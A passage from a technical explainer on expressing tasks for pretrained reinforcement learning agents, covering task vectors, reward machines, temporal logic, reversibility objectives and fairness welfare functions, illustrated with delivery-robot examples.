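This memory helps the agent work out facts about the present that its sensors miss, such as how fast a leg is moving, but it isn't designed for goals that depend on the past. The user states a task by rating short recorded sequences, and Jeen and colleagues assume that each rating depends only on the true state at the end of the sequence. A kitchen with a fresh cup of tea is the same final state whether the visitor asked for tea or coffee, so the two sequences would have to receive the same rating. One could treat the visitor's wish as a hidden fact about the present, but this works less well for a first offence, which may leave no trace in the world and still make a second offence worse.

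The design might extend to some of these goals. Each 32-step sequence serves as an enlarged state, so a user could in principle rate sequences by whether the drink matched the order. Jeen and colleagues did not test this, and an order from 33 steps ago would fall outside the sequence. Even with two possible observations at each step, there are 2³² sequences, or about 4.3 billion, far too many for a task vector of practical length to give each its own reward.

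### Planning over directions

Alternatively, a controller outside the pretrained agent could store the visitor's order and then give the robot either a task vector for making tea or one for making coffee. This solves the problem with one bit of memory and no retraining. Han and colleagues' box-carrying robot works in much the same way, receiving a new vector for each phase of its job.

Choosing the best vector for each phase separately can lead to a poor plan. Suppose the robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Counter 1 is two steps away but ten steps from the office, while counter 2 is four steps away and three steps from the office. If the robot fetches the coffee as fast as possible, it goes to counter 1 and needs 12 steps in total, whereas going through counter 2 takes 7.

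Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, solve this by planning the vectors themselves. Their features mark the exits, which are the places where the agent can complete a sub-goal. The task is a finite automaton, much like a reward machine, and each of its internal states u has its own task vector w(u). The weight on exit j is the value of carrying on from there:

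w_j(u) = the largest value of ψ(exit j)·w(u′) over all stored policies and first actions

Here u′ is the internal state after the agent reaches exit j, and an exit that completes the task has a weight of 1. The program starts all other weights at 0 and repeats the calculation until they converge.

In the example with γ = 0.9, counter 1 gets a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and counter 2 gets 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. From the starting point, counter 1 is worth 0.9² × 0.35 ≈ 0.28 and counter 2 is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.73 ≈ 0.48, so the robot chooses counter 2. Once the robot has the coffee, the automaton changes state and the robot receives a vector for reaching the office.

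Kuric and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible policy for the whole task, even in a random environment, if the stored policies include an optimal one for every weight vector. They needed 15 policies for a delivery grid with 225 states and 12 for an office grid with 121. They compared their method with the Logical Options Framework, which learns one policy per sub-goal. On the delivery grid, each round of planning considers 60 combinations (4 exits × 15 policies) for each internal state, compared with 900 (225 states × 4 policies) for the Logical Options Framework. On the office grid, where coffee, mail and desks were each in two places, that framework found a longer route than their method did for "get coffee and mail in any order, then go to an office".

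Another test shows why one policy per sub-goal isn't enough. The agent could finish at either of two goals, but random wind blew it off course, so it did best by choosing between them as late as possible. With a reward of −1 per step, Kuric and colleagues' method averaged −19.7 and the rival method −22.7. Their set of policies included one for an equal weighting of the two goals, which is a direction between the two single-goal directions.

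A behavioural foundation model could in principle supply the policies for this kind of planning, but its policies aren't optimal, so the proof would no longer apply exactly. Kuric and colleagues tested the method only on small grids, and they warn that finding a complete set of policies could take too much computation when there are many exits.

### Combining skills with logic

Skill Machines also put an outer controller over pretrained abilities, but the controller combines them with logic instead of weights. For each condition, the agent learns a skill primitive, a set of values for reaching every possible goal. The controller takes the larger of two values for "A or B" and the smaller for "A and B". For "not A", it subtracts A's values from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. It then plans over a reward machine and assigns one combination to each of the machine's internal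 states.

These combinations can express some objectives that weighted sums can't. One of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' tasks was to collect objects that were blue or square, but not both. Weighted sums of colour and shape can't express this, for the same reason they couldn't in the example of the orange boxes and blue triangles.

In the office, the agent learned 11 primitives over 100,000 steps and then attempted four tasks without further training. The hardest task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, without ever breaking a decoration. Across 60 runs, the agent was close to optimal from the start. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the hardest task, even after 400,000 steps. Using the composed skills to guide further Q-learning gave the best results overall. In a video game, neural networks learned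 the primitives from images. The resulting skills were less exact, and their errors sometimes added up to failure on the harder tasks.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that their controller always completes the task in a deterministic world if the agent can satisfy every condition in the reward machine from every state. The plan may be longer than necessary, because the controller chooses each skill without considering what comes after it. When they turned one of the coffee locations into a trap, the agent walked into it whenever it was the nearest coffee location. In a second task in the altered office, the controller selected two conditions that no location satisfied together, and the agent failed every time. Further learning corrected both problems.

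### Recognising events

An outer controller depends on the accuracy of its labels. If a detector wrongly reports "coffee collected" on 1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A controller that acted on every report would often send the robot to the office without coffee.

Engineers used to write the labelling function by hand for each environment. Li, Klassen and colleagues instead train it on recorded runs in which someone has marked which conditions hold. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) automate more of the work by having a language model write the reward machine from a description in ordinary words and a vision-language model label the images.

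To allow for mistakes, they keep a probability for each internal state and update it after every image, using the labeller's known error rates. They also use facts about the environment, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so that a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task too early. The reward at each step is the change in the estimated total reward the machine has given so far. In all three test environments, this method succeeded more often than earlier ways of getting rewards from vision-language models.

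### Formulas as task inputs

Recent systems give the formula to the agent directly. In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) convert an LTL formula into a graph and train a network to turn the graph into a vector. After every step, a program reduces the formula to what remains to be done. For example, "eventually coffee, then eventually the office" becomes "eventually the office" once the robot has the coffee. The shortened formula serves as the agent's memory, and the vector changes with it. Success rates on unfamiliar manipulation tasks were 15 to 45 per cent higher than with earlier encodings.

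*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula as the only task input for a robot policy built on a large vision-language model. On CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, the policy completed five tasks in a row in 62.3 per cent of attempts, against 48.6 per cent for a similar model given instructions in words. The gain depended on pretraining on temporal logic, without which the rate with formulas fell to 30.8 per cent.

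Both systems turn a formula into a list of numbers, but these numbers aren't weights on features. The network has to learn what each list means, and the sum of two lists may not describe the combination of their tasks.

The formula in Liu and colleagues' system, unlike Zhang and colleagues', stays the same throughout a run. It specifies the required sequence of events but not which have already happened, so the policy has to infer its progress from the current images. On LIBERO-Mem, a benchmark for tasks that depend on the past, the system succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts without any record of earlier observations, against 45 per cent for a model given instructions in words. Its successes probably depend on clues that earlier steps leave in the scene. The kitchen has no such clues, so a robot with the right formula but no memory of the order would still make the wrong drink half the time.

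## Objectives about what the agent could still do

Some instructions are about what an agent could do, which a complete record of what it did doesn't show. Skalse and Abate call such objectives modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot that never goes back may still have obeyed this, or it may have lost the ability to return without anything visibly going wrong. Other examples are to do nothing that can't be undone, and to leave other people's options open, for instance by not parking across the only exit even when nobody wants to leave.

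Such objectives are useful partly because they leave a margin for error. Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulator that underestimates how slippery the floor is. The robot may drive along the top of a staircase if it avoids only unsafe states, but it will keep further away if it also avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one.

### One environment or all of them

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state. A Markov reward does not depend on τ. For example, a modal reward could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't reach the start.

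Their theorem has two parts:

- For every modal reward and every transition function, some Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order under that transition function.
- No single Markov reward does this under all transition functions, unless the modal reward is vacuous.

"Vacuous" means that some fixed Markov reward gives the right ranking for every transition function, so the second part is true by definition. The first part is almost as easy to prove, because once τ is fixed, R◇(s, a, τ) assigns one number to each state and action. Showing that a particular instruction is affected still requires finding environments in which no single reward gives all the required rankings.

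Within one environment, a modal objective thus passes both the mixture and equal-occupancy tests, whereas limits and objectives about the past can fail them. Problems arise when the same instruction has to work in more than one environment.

### A door that may lock

Suppose the delivery robot starts in a hall next to a storeroom. At each step it can stay where it is or try to go through the door. In one building the door opens from both sides, but in another it locks behind the robot and traps it in the storeroom.

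The manager wants the robot in the storeroom, provided that it could still return to the hall. Her modal reward is 1 for each unit of time in the storeroom, minus 2 for each unit in any state from which the hall is out of reach. With γ = 0.9, two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Time in hall | Time in storeroom | Value with two-way door | Value with locking door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
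| Enter and stay | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 − 18 = −9 |

Under the manager's objective, entering is better than waiting in one building and worse in the other. Each policy has the same occupancy measure in both buildings, so any fixed Markov reward gives it the same value in both. Such a reward can't reverse the ranking, so the manager's objective is not vacuous.

A general utility also fails, because it depends only on the occupancy measure. Memory doesn't help either, because a robot that enters and stays has the same history in both buildings and would discover the lock only by trying the door.

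If the robot's two features mark the hall and the storeroom, the manager can express the same instruction with the task vector (0, 1) in the building with the two-way door and with the opposite vector, (0, −1), in the other building.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) includes pairs of simulated environments much like these two buildings. In one pair, a trap pulls on a moving point that can push back with a force of at most 1. The layout is identical in both versions, but the trap pulls with a force greater than 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. With the largest trap, agents trained with three methods for learning without resets ended almost every run stuck in the first version and none in the second. These agents had ordinary rewards, so the experiment shows how much the dynamics can matter, but not whether a modal objective would have kept the agents out of the trap.

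### Computing which states allow return

In a fixed, known building, an engineer can work out which states allow return and reward those. The first part of the theorem shows that this always works. Skalse and Abate object that listing the states by hand takes detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments.

This objection is weaker for pretrained agents, because they have already learned long-run predictions about their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state g from a state s as

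R(s; g) = the largest value, over all policies, of E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to g. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive.

Successor measures, the occupancy measures that forward-backward agents factorise, give this number cheaply. Let M(s, g) be the discounted time that a policy spends at g when it starts from s. No time at g counts until the agent arrives, and from then on the agent is in the same position as one that started there, so

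M(s, g) = E[ γ^N ] × M(g, g)

Dividing by M(g, g) gives the reachability under that policy. For example, a robot that heads for the hall and stays there spends 10 units of time in the hall if it starts there. If it starts in the storeroom, it spends 9 units in the hall with the two-way door and none with the locking door. The reachability of the hall from the storeroom is therefore 9/10 = 0.9 with the two-way door and 0 with the locking door.

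In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a distance as minus the logarithm of the same ratio under the best policy. They prove that this distance obeys the triangle inequality even when transitions are random, so going through a waypoint is never shorter than going directly. They estimate it from contrastively learned features, with no extra training.

A forward-backward agent can estimate the ratio with two dot products. With the task vector z = B(g), which sends the agent to g,

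R(s; g) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(g) / F(g, a′, z)·B(g)

where a and a′ are the agent's chosen actions in the two states. An engineer could compute this for every state in the regression batch, turn the results into a reward and fit a task vector as usual. If only a few states are traps, Touati and Ollivier's formula for forbidden states is even simpler:

z = B(target) − λ Σ B(forbidden state)

Pretraining limits the accuracy of these estimates. If the recordings contain no attempt to leave the storeroom, they contain no information about the lock. Distant places are also hard to distinguish from unreachable ones. With γ = 0.9, a hall 50 steps away has a reachability of 0.005, so a small error could make it look unreachable.

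*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses human labels, instead of calculation, to identify which recorded states are irreversible. In every irreversible state, the agent receives the same reward, which is lower than any in the task. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so a binary search can find the moment of entry with about ten labels for a run of 1,000 steps.

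### When the features can represent the answer

However the engineer obtains the reward, a task vector can represent it exactly only if the reward lies in the span of the features. In the two-room example it does, because each room has its own feature. If a single feature marked five storerooms, only one of which locks, least squares would assign all five their average reward, as it did with the tea and coffee orders. The robot would then enter the storeroom that locks as readily as the others.

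Shaik and Venkataraman offer some evidence that existing features can carry this information. When they asked a pretrained vision-language model directly whether the scene in a camera image was recoverable, its answers scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a weighted sum of the model's internal features, fitted to labelled examples, scored above 0.95. This is encouraging because fitting a task vector is the same kind of operation. However, the score measures only whether recoverable states rank above the others, and the fitted detectors did not transfer to very different manipulation tasks.

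Features that describe behaviour might work better than those that describe appearance. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* proposes to recognise irreversible states by encoding how the agent behaves in them. A robot that keeps trying a locked door behaves differently from one that walks out, even if the rooms look identical.

### When the dynamics change

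A vector fitted in one building can be wrong in another. If someone replaces the two-way door with a locking one, the vector (0, 1) still sends the robot into the storeroom. The robot's predictions are also out of date. Yu and Lengyel (2026) note in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* that changes in the policy or the environment make learned predictions of this kind obsolete.

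Training on both buildings doesn't help if the robot can't observe which one it is in. Suppose that half of the recorded attempts to leave the storeroom succeed. Training on single transitions then treats the lock as a fresh coin-flip at every attempt, so the estimated reachability x of the hall satisfies

x = 0.9 (½ × 1 + ½ × x)

which gives x ≈ 0.82. This is close to the 0.9 of the two-way door, although the true value in the other building is 0. The robot would treat a locked door as one that sticks.

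Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found a similar effect in grids where the agent sees its coordinates but not which doors are open. A forward-backward agent trained on many layouts blends the futures it predicts across them and learns a policy that suits none of them. To address this, they added a network that infers the dynamics from a short recording in the new environment. On unfamiliar four-room layouts, their best version scored 0.61, compared with 0.15 for the standard agent.

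In principle, this also makes the modal objective expressible. If the state includes the type of door, "storeroom, two-way door" and "storeroom, locking door" are different states, and one reward can give 1 to the first and −1 to the second. But Bobrin and colleagues supply the inferred dynamics only to the forward part of the agent, because supplying them to the backward part made performance worse. The backward part, which turns a reward into a task vector, still receives only the coordinates. Their agent can therefore find its way around closed doors, but its task vector can't make the storeroom's reward depend on the lock.

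### Learning the objective directly

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn modal objectives without listing states. The designer supplies one or more affordances, each consisting of an ordinary reward and a discount factor. An affordance represents something the agent could do, such as returning to the start. The reward for the real task may depend on V*, the best value the agent could achieve on each affordance from its current or next state.

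The agent learns an action-value function for each affordance, plus one for the whole objective. It uses an off-policy method such as Q-learning, so it can learn how well it could return to the start while doing something else. At each step, it computes the reward for the whole objective from its current estimates of V*. As the estimates improve, this reward approaches the true one. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small, finite environments, but they have not implemented it. They also worry that an agent focused on its main task will explore too little to learn its affordances quickly.

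For the return instruction, they suggest multiplying the task reward by tanh(V*), which is 0 if return is impossible and close to 1 if it is easy. In the building with the locking door, this makes the storeroom worth 0, the same as waiting in the hall, so the robot has no reason to avoid being locked in. The formula is worse if the task gives −1 per step until a delivery is complete, because getting locked in cancels the penalties. Subtracting a penalty for lost reachability, as the manager's reward does, avoids both problems.

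A forward-backward agent already has approximate values for many affordances, because reaching any given state is one of its tasks. The engineer could keep the same modal rule and, in each building, update the agent's predictions and then refit the task vector.

### When the answer depends on later behaviour

Whether an agent can return also depends on its skill. Shaik and Venkataraman tested a safety system that overrides the agent when its estimated chance of recovery falls too low. With a fairly large trap, 88 per cent of runs still ended stuck, but none did when the system was guided by the simulator's true answers. They attribute the failures to an undertrained recovery policy. An ideal agent can therefore recover from states that the actual agent cannot, and a reward based on the actual agent's abilities has to change as the agent learns.

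Other people's options are harder to represent because they can depend on what the agent will do next. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a grid world where a door stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. Suppose the helper is on the switch, and a visitor can reach 16 squares with the door open and 6 with it closed. The visitor has 16 squares available if the helper stays and 6 if it is about to leave. The current state and the layout are the same in both cases, so no list of states can record how many options the visitor has.

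Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the other agent's options given the helper's actions over the same few steps, so the measure depends on the policy the helper is still learning. Their helpers often did about as well as ones trained on the other agent's actual reward. A measure that assumed the helper would do whatever helps most would give full credit to a robot elsewhere in the building because it could go to the switch, even if it never did. A reward for standing on the switch would produce the right behaviour in that building, but an engineer would first have to work out that the robot should stand there.

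Maximising options can also lead an agent to interfere with people. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for how well it could still carry out a range of possible future tasks. Rewarding only the ability to return to the start is the special case with one future task. If someone is about to eat a meal, eating it will make any future task involving the food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. To prevent this, the paper counts only tasks that would still be possible if the agent had done nothing since the start. The reward then depends on elapsed time as well as the current state, so a task vector could express it only if the state included a clock.

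*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extend the idea to groups. The robot in the 2026 paper estimates how well each person could attain each of many possible goals, without any estimate of which goals people actually have. It combines these estimates into a measure of each person's power, then aggregates that measure over people and time. The calculation requires a model of how people behave as well as a model of the building. For example, if a receptionist stops unlocking the storeroom on request, everyone who uses the room loses an option, even though the door and the robot have not changed.

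## Fairness over time and between people

An agent that serves several people has to divide its help between them. Suppose that the delivery robot makes ten deliveries a day, that Priya and Tom each want as many as possible, and that there is no discounting within the day. The manager can choose between four plans:

| Plan | Deliveries to Priya and Tom | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Always serve Priya | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
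| Always serve Tom | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Toss a coin each morning and serve only the winner | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Take turns | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The coin-flip is fair in expectation, because Priya and Tom each get five deliveries on average. Taking turns is also fair within each run, because each of them gets exactly five every time.

No task vector can express either kind of fairness. A manager who wants equal expected shares ranks the coin-flip above always serving Priya and above always serving Tom, which fails the mixture test. A manager who wants equal shares every day ranks taking turns above the coin-flip. But the robot spends the same expected time on each person under both plans, so this ranking fails the equal-occupancy test. (With discounting, whoever went first would have a small advantage, which the robot could remove by tossing a coin for the first turn.)

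A general utility can express fairness in expectation, for example as the smaller of the two expected totals. It can't express fairness within each run, since it depends only on the occupancy measure. The robot also needs a memory to track whose turn it is.

Which kind of fairness matters depends partly on what there is to share. If two patients need the only available kidney, an equal chance is the most a hospital can offer. Deliveries are easy to split, so Tom has little reason to accept losing a coin toss. The number of days matters too. Over 100 days, a daily coin toss would give Priya between 40 and 60 winning days about 96 per cent of the time, so a plan that is unfair every day can be roughly fair over a season.

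### Maximin, Nash and Gini welfare

A welfare function turns a list of people's totals, u₁ to uₙ, into a single number. Three common ones are:

maximin = the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ

Nash = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Gini = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

In the Gini formula, u₍₁₎ is the smallest total, u₍₂₎ is the next smallest, and so on. The weights are positive and decreasing, and the table uses 0.7 and 0.3.

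| Totals | Plain sum | Maximin | Nash | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (9, 3) | 12 | 3 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the first two rows to argue against plain sums, which rank giving one person 10 and the other nothing above giving both 4. The last row shows that the three functions also differ from each other, since Nash welfare allows some inequality in exchange for a larger total and maximin does not.

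None of the three functions is a weighted sum with fixed weights. All three treat Priya and Tom alike, so a weighted sum could match them only if its weights were equal. With equal weights, however, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) tie, whereas all three functions rank (5, 5) first. The Gini formula does use weights, but it assigns them by rank rather than by person, so the weight of 0.7 goes to whichever of the two is behind.

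Skalse and Abate use their theorem on several rewards to show that a Markov reward can rank policies by maximin over expected totals if and only if the same person has the lowest total, or ties for it, under every policy. For example, if Priya also benefited from every delivery to Tom, his total could never exceed hers, and a reward for serving Tom would be enough.

A practical advantage of Nash welfare is that the units used for each person don't affect how it ranks outcomes. Doubling every number for Tom multiplies all the scores by √2 and leaves their order unchanged. Fan and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. When all three were worth the same, an agent with fixed weights neglected swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximised Nash welfare collected about the same mixture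 in both cases.

### Harsanyi's defence of weighted sums

Weighted sums also have a serious argument in their favour. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that they follow from premises that many people find hard to reject. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the premises in terms of what is good for each person and what is morally good:

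- How good an uncertain prospect is for each person obeys the four classical axioms of expected utility.
- How good it is overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The name of this premise is ex-ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.

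The proof is short for two people. Let V(a, b) be the moral utility of an outcome that has utility a for Priya and b for Tom, and let getting nothing count as 0 on every scale. Now compare two coin-flips:

| Coin | Shared luck | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|
| heads | (a, b) | (a, 0) |
| tails | (0, 0) | (0, b) |

Priya has a half chance of a in both columns, and Tom has a half chance of b. The two prospects are equally good for each of them, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Since moral utility is an expected utility,

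½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When Tom gets nothing either way, ex-ante Pareto makes the moral ranking follow Priya's, so V(a, 0) must be her utility times a fixed weight. The same holds for Tom, which gives

V(a, b) = w_P a + w_T b

Each kind of fairness conflicts with a different premise. Fairness within each run conflicts with ex-ante Pareto. If a and b are equal, Priya and Tom always end up equally well off under shared luck and never do under opposite luck. An egalitarian therefore prefers shared luck, although neither Priya nor Tom does.

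Fairness in expectation conflicts with the independence axiom for moral evaluation, an objection the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose two patients need a single kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the description of the outcome is incomplete. Receiving a kidney after a fair coin toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism, and once the descriptions include this difference, preferring the coin toss no longer violates independence. The reply is reasonable, but an agent could act on it only if its state included how the choice was made.

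Giving up ex-ante Pareto also has a drawback. Suppose taking turns wastes time, so Priya and Tom get four deliveries each instead of five. If each extra delivery is worth as much to them as the last, both would prefer the coin-flip, which gives each an expected five. A manager who applies maximin to each day's totals would still make them take turns, against both their wishes.

Harsanyi's theorem allows a preference for equal splits, because it adds up utilities rather than deliveries. If each person values a total of u deliveries at √u, the split (5, 5) has a total utility of 2√5 ≈ 4.47, while (10, 0) has only √10 ≈ 3.16. But as with attitudes to risk, the square root applies to the whole day's total, so a reward can express it only if the state includes a running total for each person. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. The units of each person's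 utility scale are arbitrary, so someone has to decide how to compare Priya's gains with Tom's.

### Agents that keep a tally

Researchers disagree about whether to apply a welfare function to expected totals or to the totals in each run. Fan and colleagues maximise the average welfare of the runs, because a policy could otherwise count as fair while treating someone unfairly in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the welfare of expected totals in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. But their method rewards each step by how much it raises the welfare of the totals so far. These rewards add up to the welfare of the actual run, so when outcomes are random, the method maximises the average welfare of the runs, as Fan and colleagues do. With the Gini weights above, it would score the coin-flip at 3, although the welfare of the expected totals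 is 5.

Fairness within each run is harder to achieve. Fan and colleagues proved that getting arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare is NP-hard, even in a deterministic environment, whereas an efficient method exists for the Nash welfare of expected totals.

They also show how much memory can matter. Suppose chance gives one of n people a unit of benefit, and the agent must then give a unit to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who has already benefited leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with one unit and Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so with five people the average Nash welfare is 0.2.

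For a pretrained agent, the simplest remedy is to alternate between task vectors, one for each person. Fan and colleagues tested a similar idea with separately trained policies in a simulated taxi, where each route counted as a different user. No fixed weights led the taxi to serve every route. The best fixed weights gave the most deliveries in total but the lowest Nash welfare. Switching policies every 227 steps came close to the Nash welfare of an agent that tracked each user's total. Switching worked less well in the world with gold, gems and swords, because an agent looking for one resource passed by others nearby.

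Siddique and colleagues instead leave a trained policy unchanged and add a second network, QFair, which sees the running totals. QFair scores each action by its expected effect on Gini welfare, and the agent combines these scores with the original policy's preferences. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this kept the two populations more balanced than the original policies did. The results were much weaker in a world with four crops, where the original policy was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

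| Agent | Total reward | Least-harvested crop | Most-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO with QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

QFair raised the total but barely increased the yield of the least-harvested crop. This may be because it learns from the original policy's behaviour, with a few random actions mixed in, and so has little experience of harvesting the neglected crops. Training on Gini welfare from the start wasn't reliable either. With a different learning algorithm, A2C, the least-harvested crop yielded nothing.

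### When to check for fairness

An allocation may be unfair even if everyone has received the same total by the end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical plan to send 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. One option is to send country A 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B 20,000 in each of the last two. Another is to send each country 10,000 doses every month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either option, but under the first, B waits two months while its people fall ill.

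Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four versions of fairness by when someone checks the totals. The table applies them to ten deliveries, comparing a robot that serves Priya five times and then Tom five times with one that alternates between them. Each score is the sum of the gaps between the two people's totals at every check, so lower is fairer.

| Version | When to check | Five, then five | Taking turns |
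|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | After every second delivery | 12 | 0 |
| Anytime | After every delivery | 25 | 5 |
| Bounded | When a chosen condition holds, here when someone first reaches five deliveries | 5 | 1 |

Adding up gaps ignores who was ahead. If Priya leads all morning and Tom leads all afternoon, a manager might feel the two periods cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also allow measures that track each person's advantage or disadvantage over time.

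All these versions need state augmentation, and Alamdari and colleagues proved when a finite memory is enough. Each person's status must have only finitely many possible values, and a finite machine, similar to a reward machine, must be able to compute the current status from the history. A record of who had the last delivery qualifies, but a count with no upper limit does not. A run of fixed length limits the counts, so they qualify, but the number of possible combinations can be very large. If a shop gives out at most 100 doughnuts to five customers, there are about 97 million possible sets of totals.

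An agent could never experience every possible set of past totals, so Alamdari and colleagues propose FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories). After each real step, the program copies the experience with different past totals and calculates the reward each copy would have earned. This is valid because the totals affect the reward but not what happens next in the environment. Developers of a pretrained agent could add imagined totals to their recorded data in the same way.

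They tested FairQCM in two simulations:

- A shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. A doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The reward at each step was the logarithm of Nash welfare, with 1 added to every total, and FairQCM added up to 32 imagined experiences per step. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, it achieved higher Nash welfare than agents that stored the same totals without imagined experiences, and than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember.
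- A bank makes loans over 40 steps to four people in two groups, whose initial chances of repayment are 50 and 90 per cent. It must earn a profit of at least 10 per cent and keep the number of loans to each group as equal as possible. Every method met the profit target, and FairQCM kept the groups closest to equal.

### Letting the past fade

In a long run, a complete tally becomes unwieldy. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to shrink each person's tally a little at every step:

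new tally = γ_p × old tally + latest benefit

The past-discount factor γ_p lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the tally counts only the present step, and at 1 it counts every past step in full. If γ_p is below 1 and no single benefit exceeds u_max, the tally never exceeds u_max/(1 − γ_p), however long the run. With benefits of at most 1, the limit is 10 for γ_p = 0.9 and 100 for γ_p = 0.99. A benefit's weight halves after about 7 steps at 0.9 and about 69 steps at 0.99.

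The memory stops growing with time, but it can still be very large. With γ_p = 0.99 and tallies rounded to whole units, each person's tally has about 100 possible values, so the tallies of ten people have about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations.

Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Priya is the only user for ten deliveries and then Tom joins. A robot with a complete memory that always serves the person with the lower tally gives Tom the next ten deliveries. With γ_p = 0.9, Priya's tally is only 6.5 when Tom arrives and shrinks further while he is served, so he overtakes her after five deliveries. Kumar and Yeoh use a similar example to argue that a complete memory can be unfair to people who were there first. With fading, however, Tom may never make up the other five deliveries.

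In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, an agent distributed two resources per step among ten people, two of whom always benefited greatly. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per setting, and inequality was measured using the true, undiscounted totals. The agent with complete memory did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memories kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin required 0.99.

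These results show that agents learn more easily with a fading memory, but they don't rule out complete memory. A million steps is only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that agents with complete memory might catch up with more training. Since the agents with fading memory did better on undiscounted totals, a manager could use fading only as a training aid, without believing that old unfairness matters less.

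Kumar and Yeoh suggest that people believe this, citing psychological research that people think about distant events more abstractly, give less weight to outcomes far off in time, and forgive more readily as time passes. This evidence is indirect, and they collected no human judgements of their own. The forgiveness studies concern personal wrongs and violence between groups, and someone who has forgiven a debt may still think it was owed. Kumar and Yeoh also say, however, that complete memory is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting past disparities is crucial.

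The reason for a gap may matter more than its age. A tally records only amounts, so a robot that relies on it treats Tom the same whether he joined late or the robot wrongly refused to serve him. But he has a much stronger claim to the missing deliveries if the robot refused him, however long ago that was.

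## One linear reward for many people's preferences in language models

A company that trains a chatbot usually has to find out what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it pays people to compare pairs of responses and fits a single reward to all their answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot to increase that reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward is often a weighted sum of learned features, so one direction has to represent the preferences of many people who disagree.

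### How a reward model scores a response

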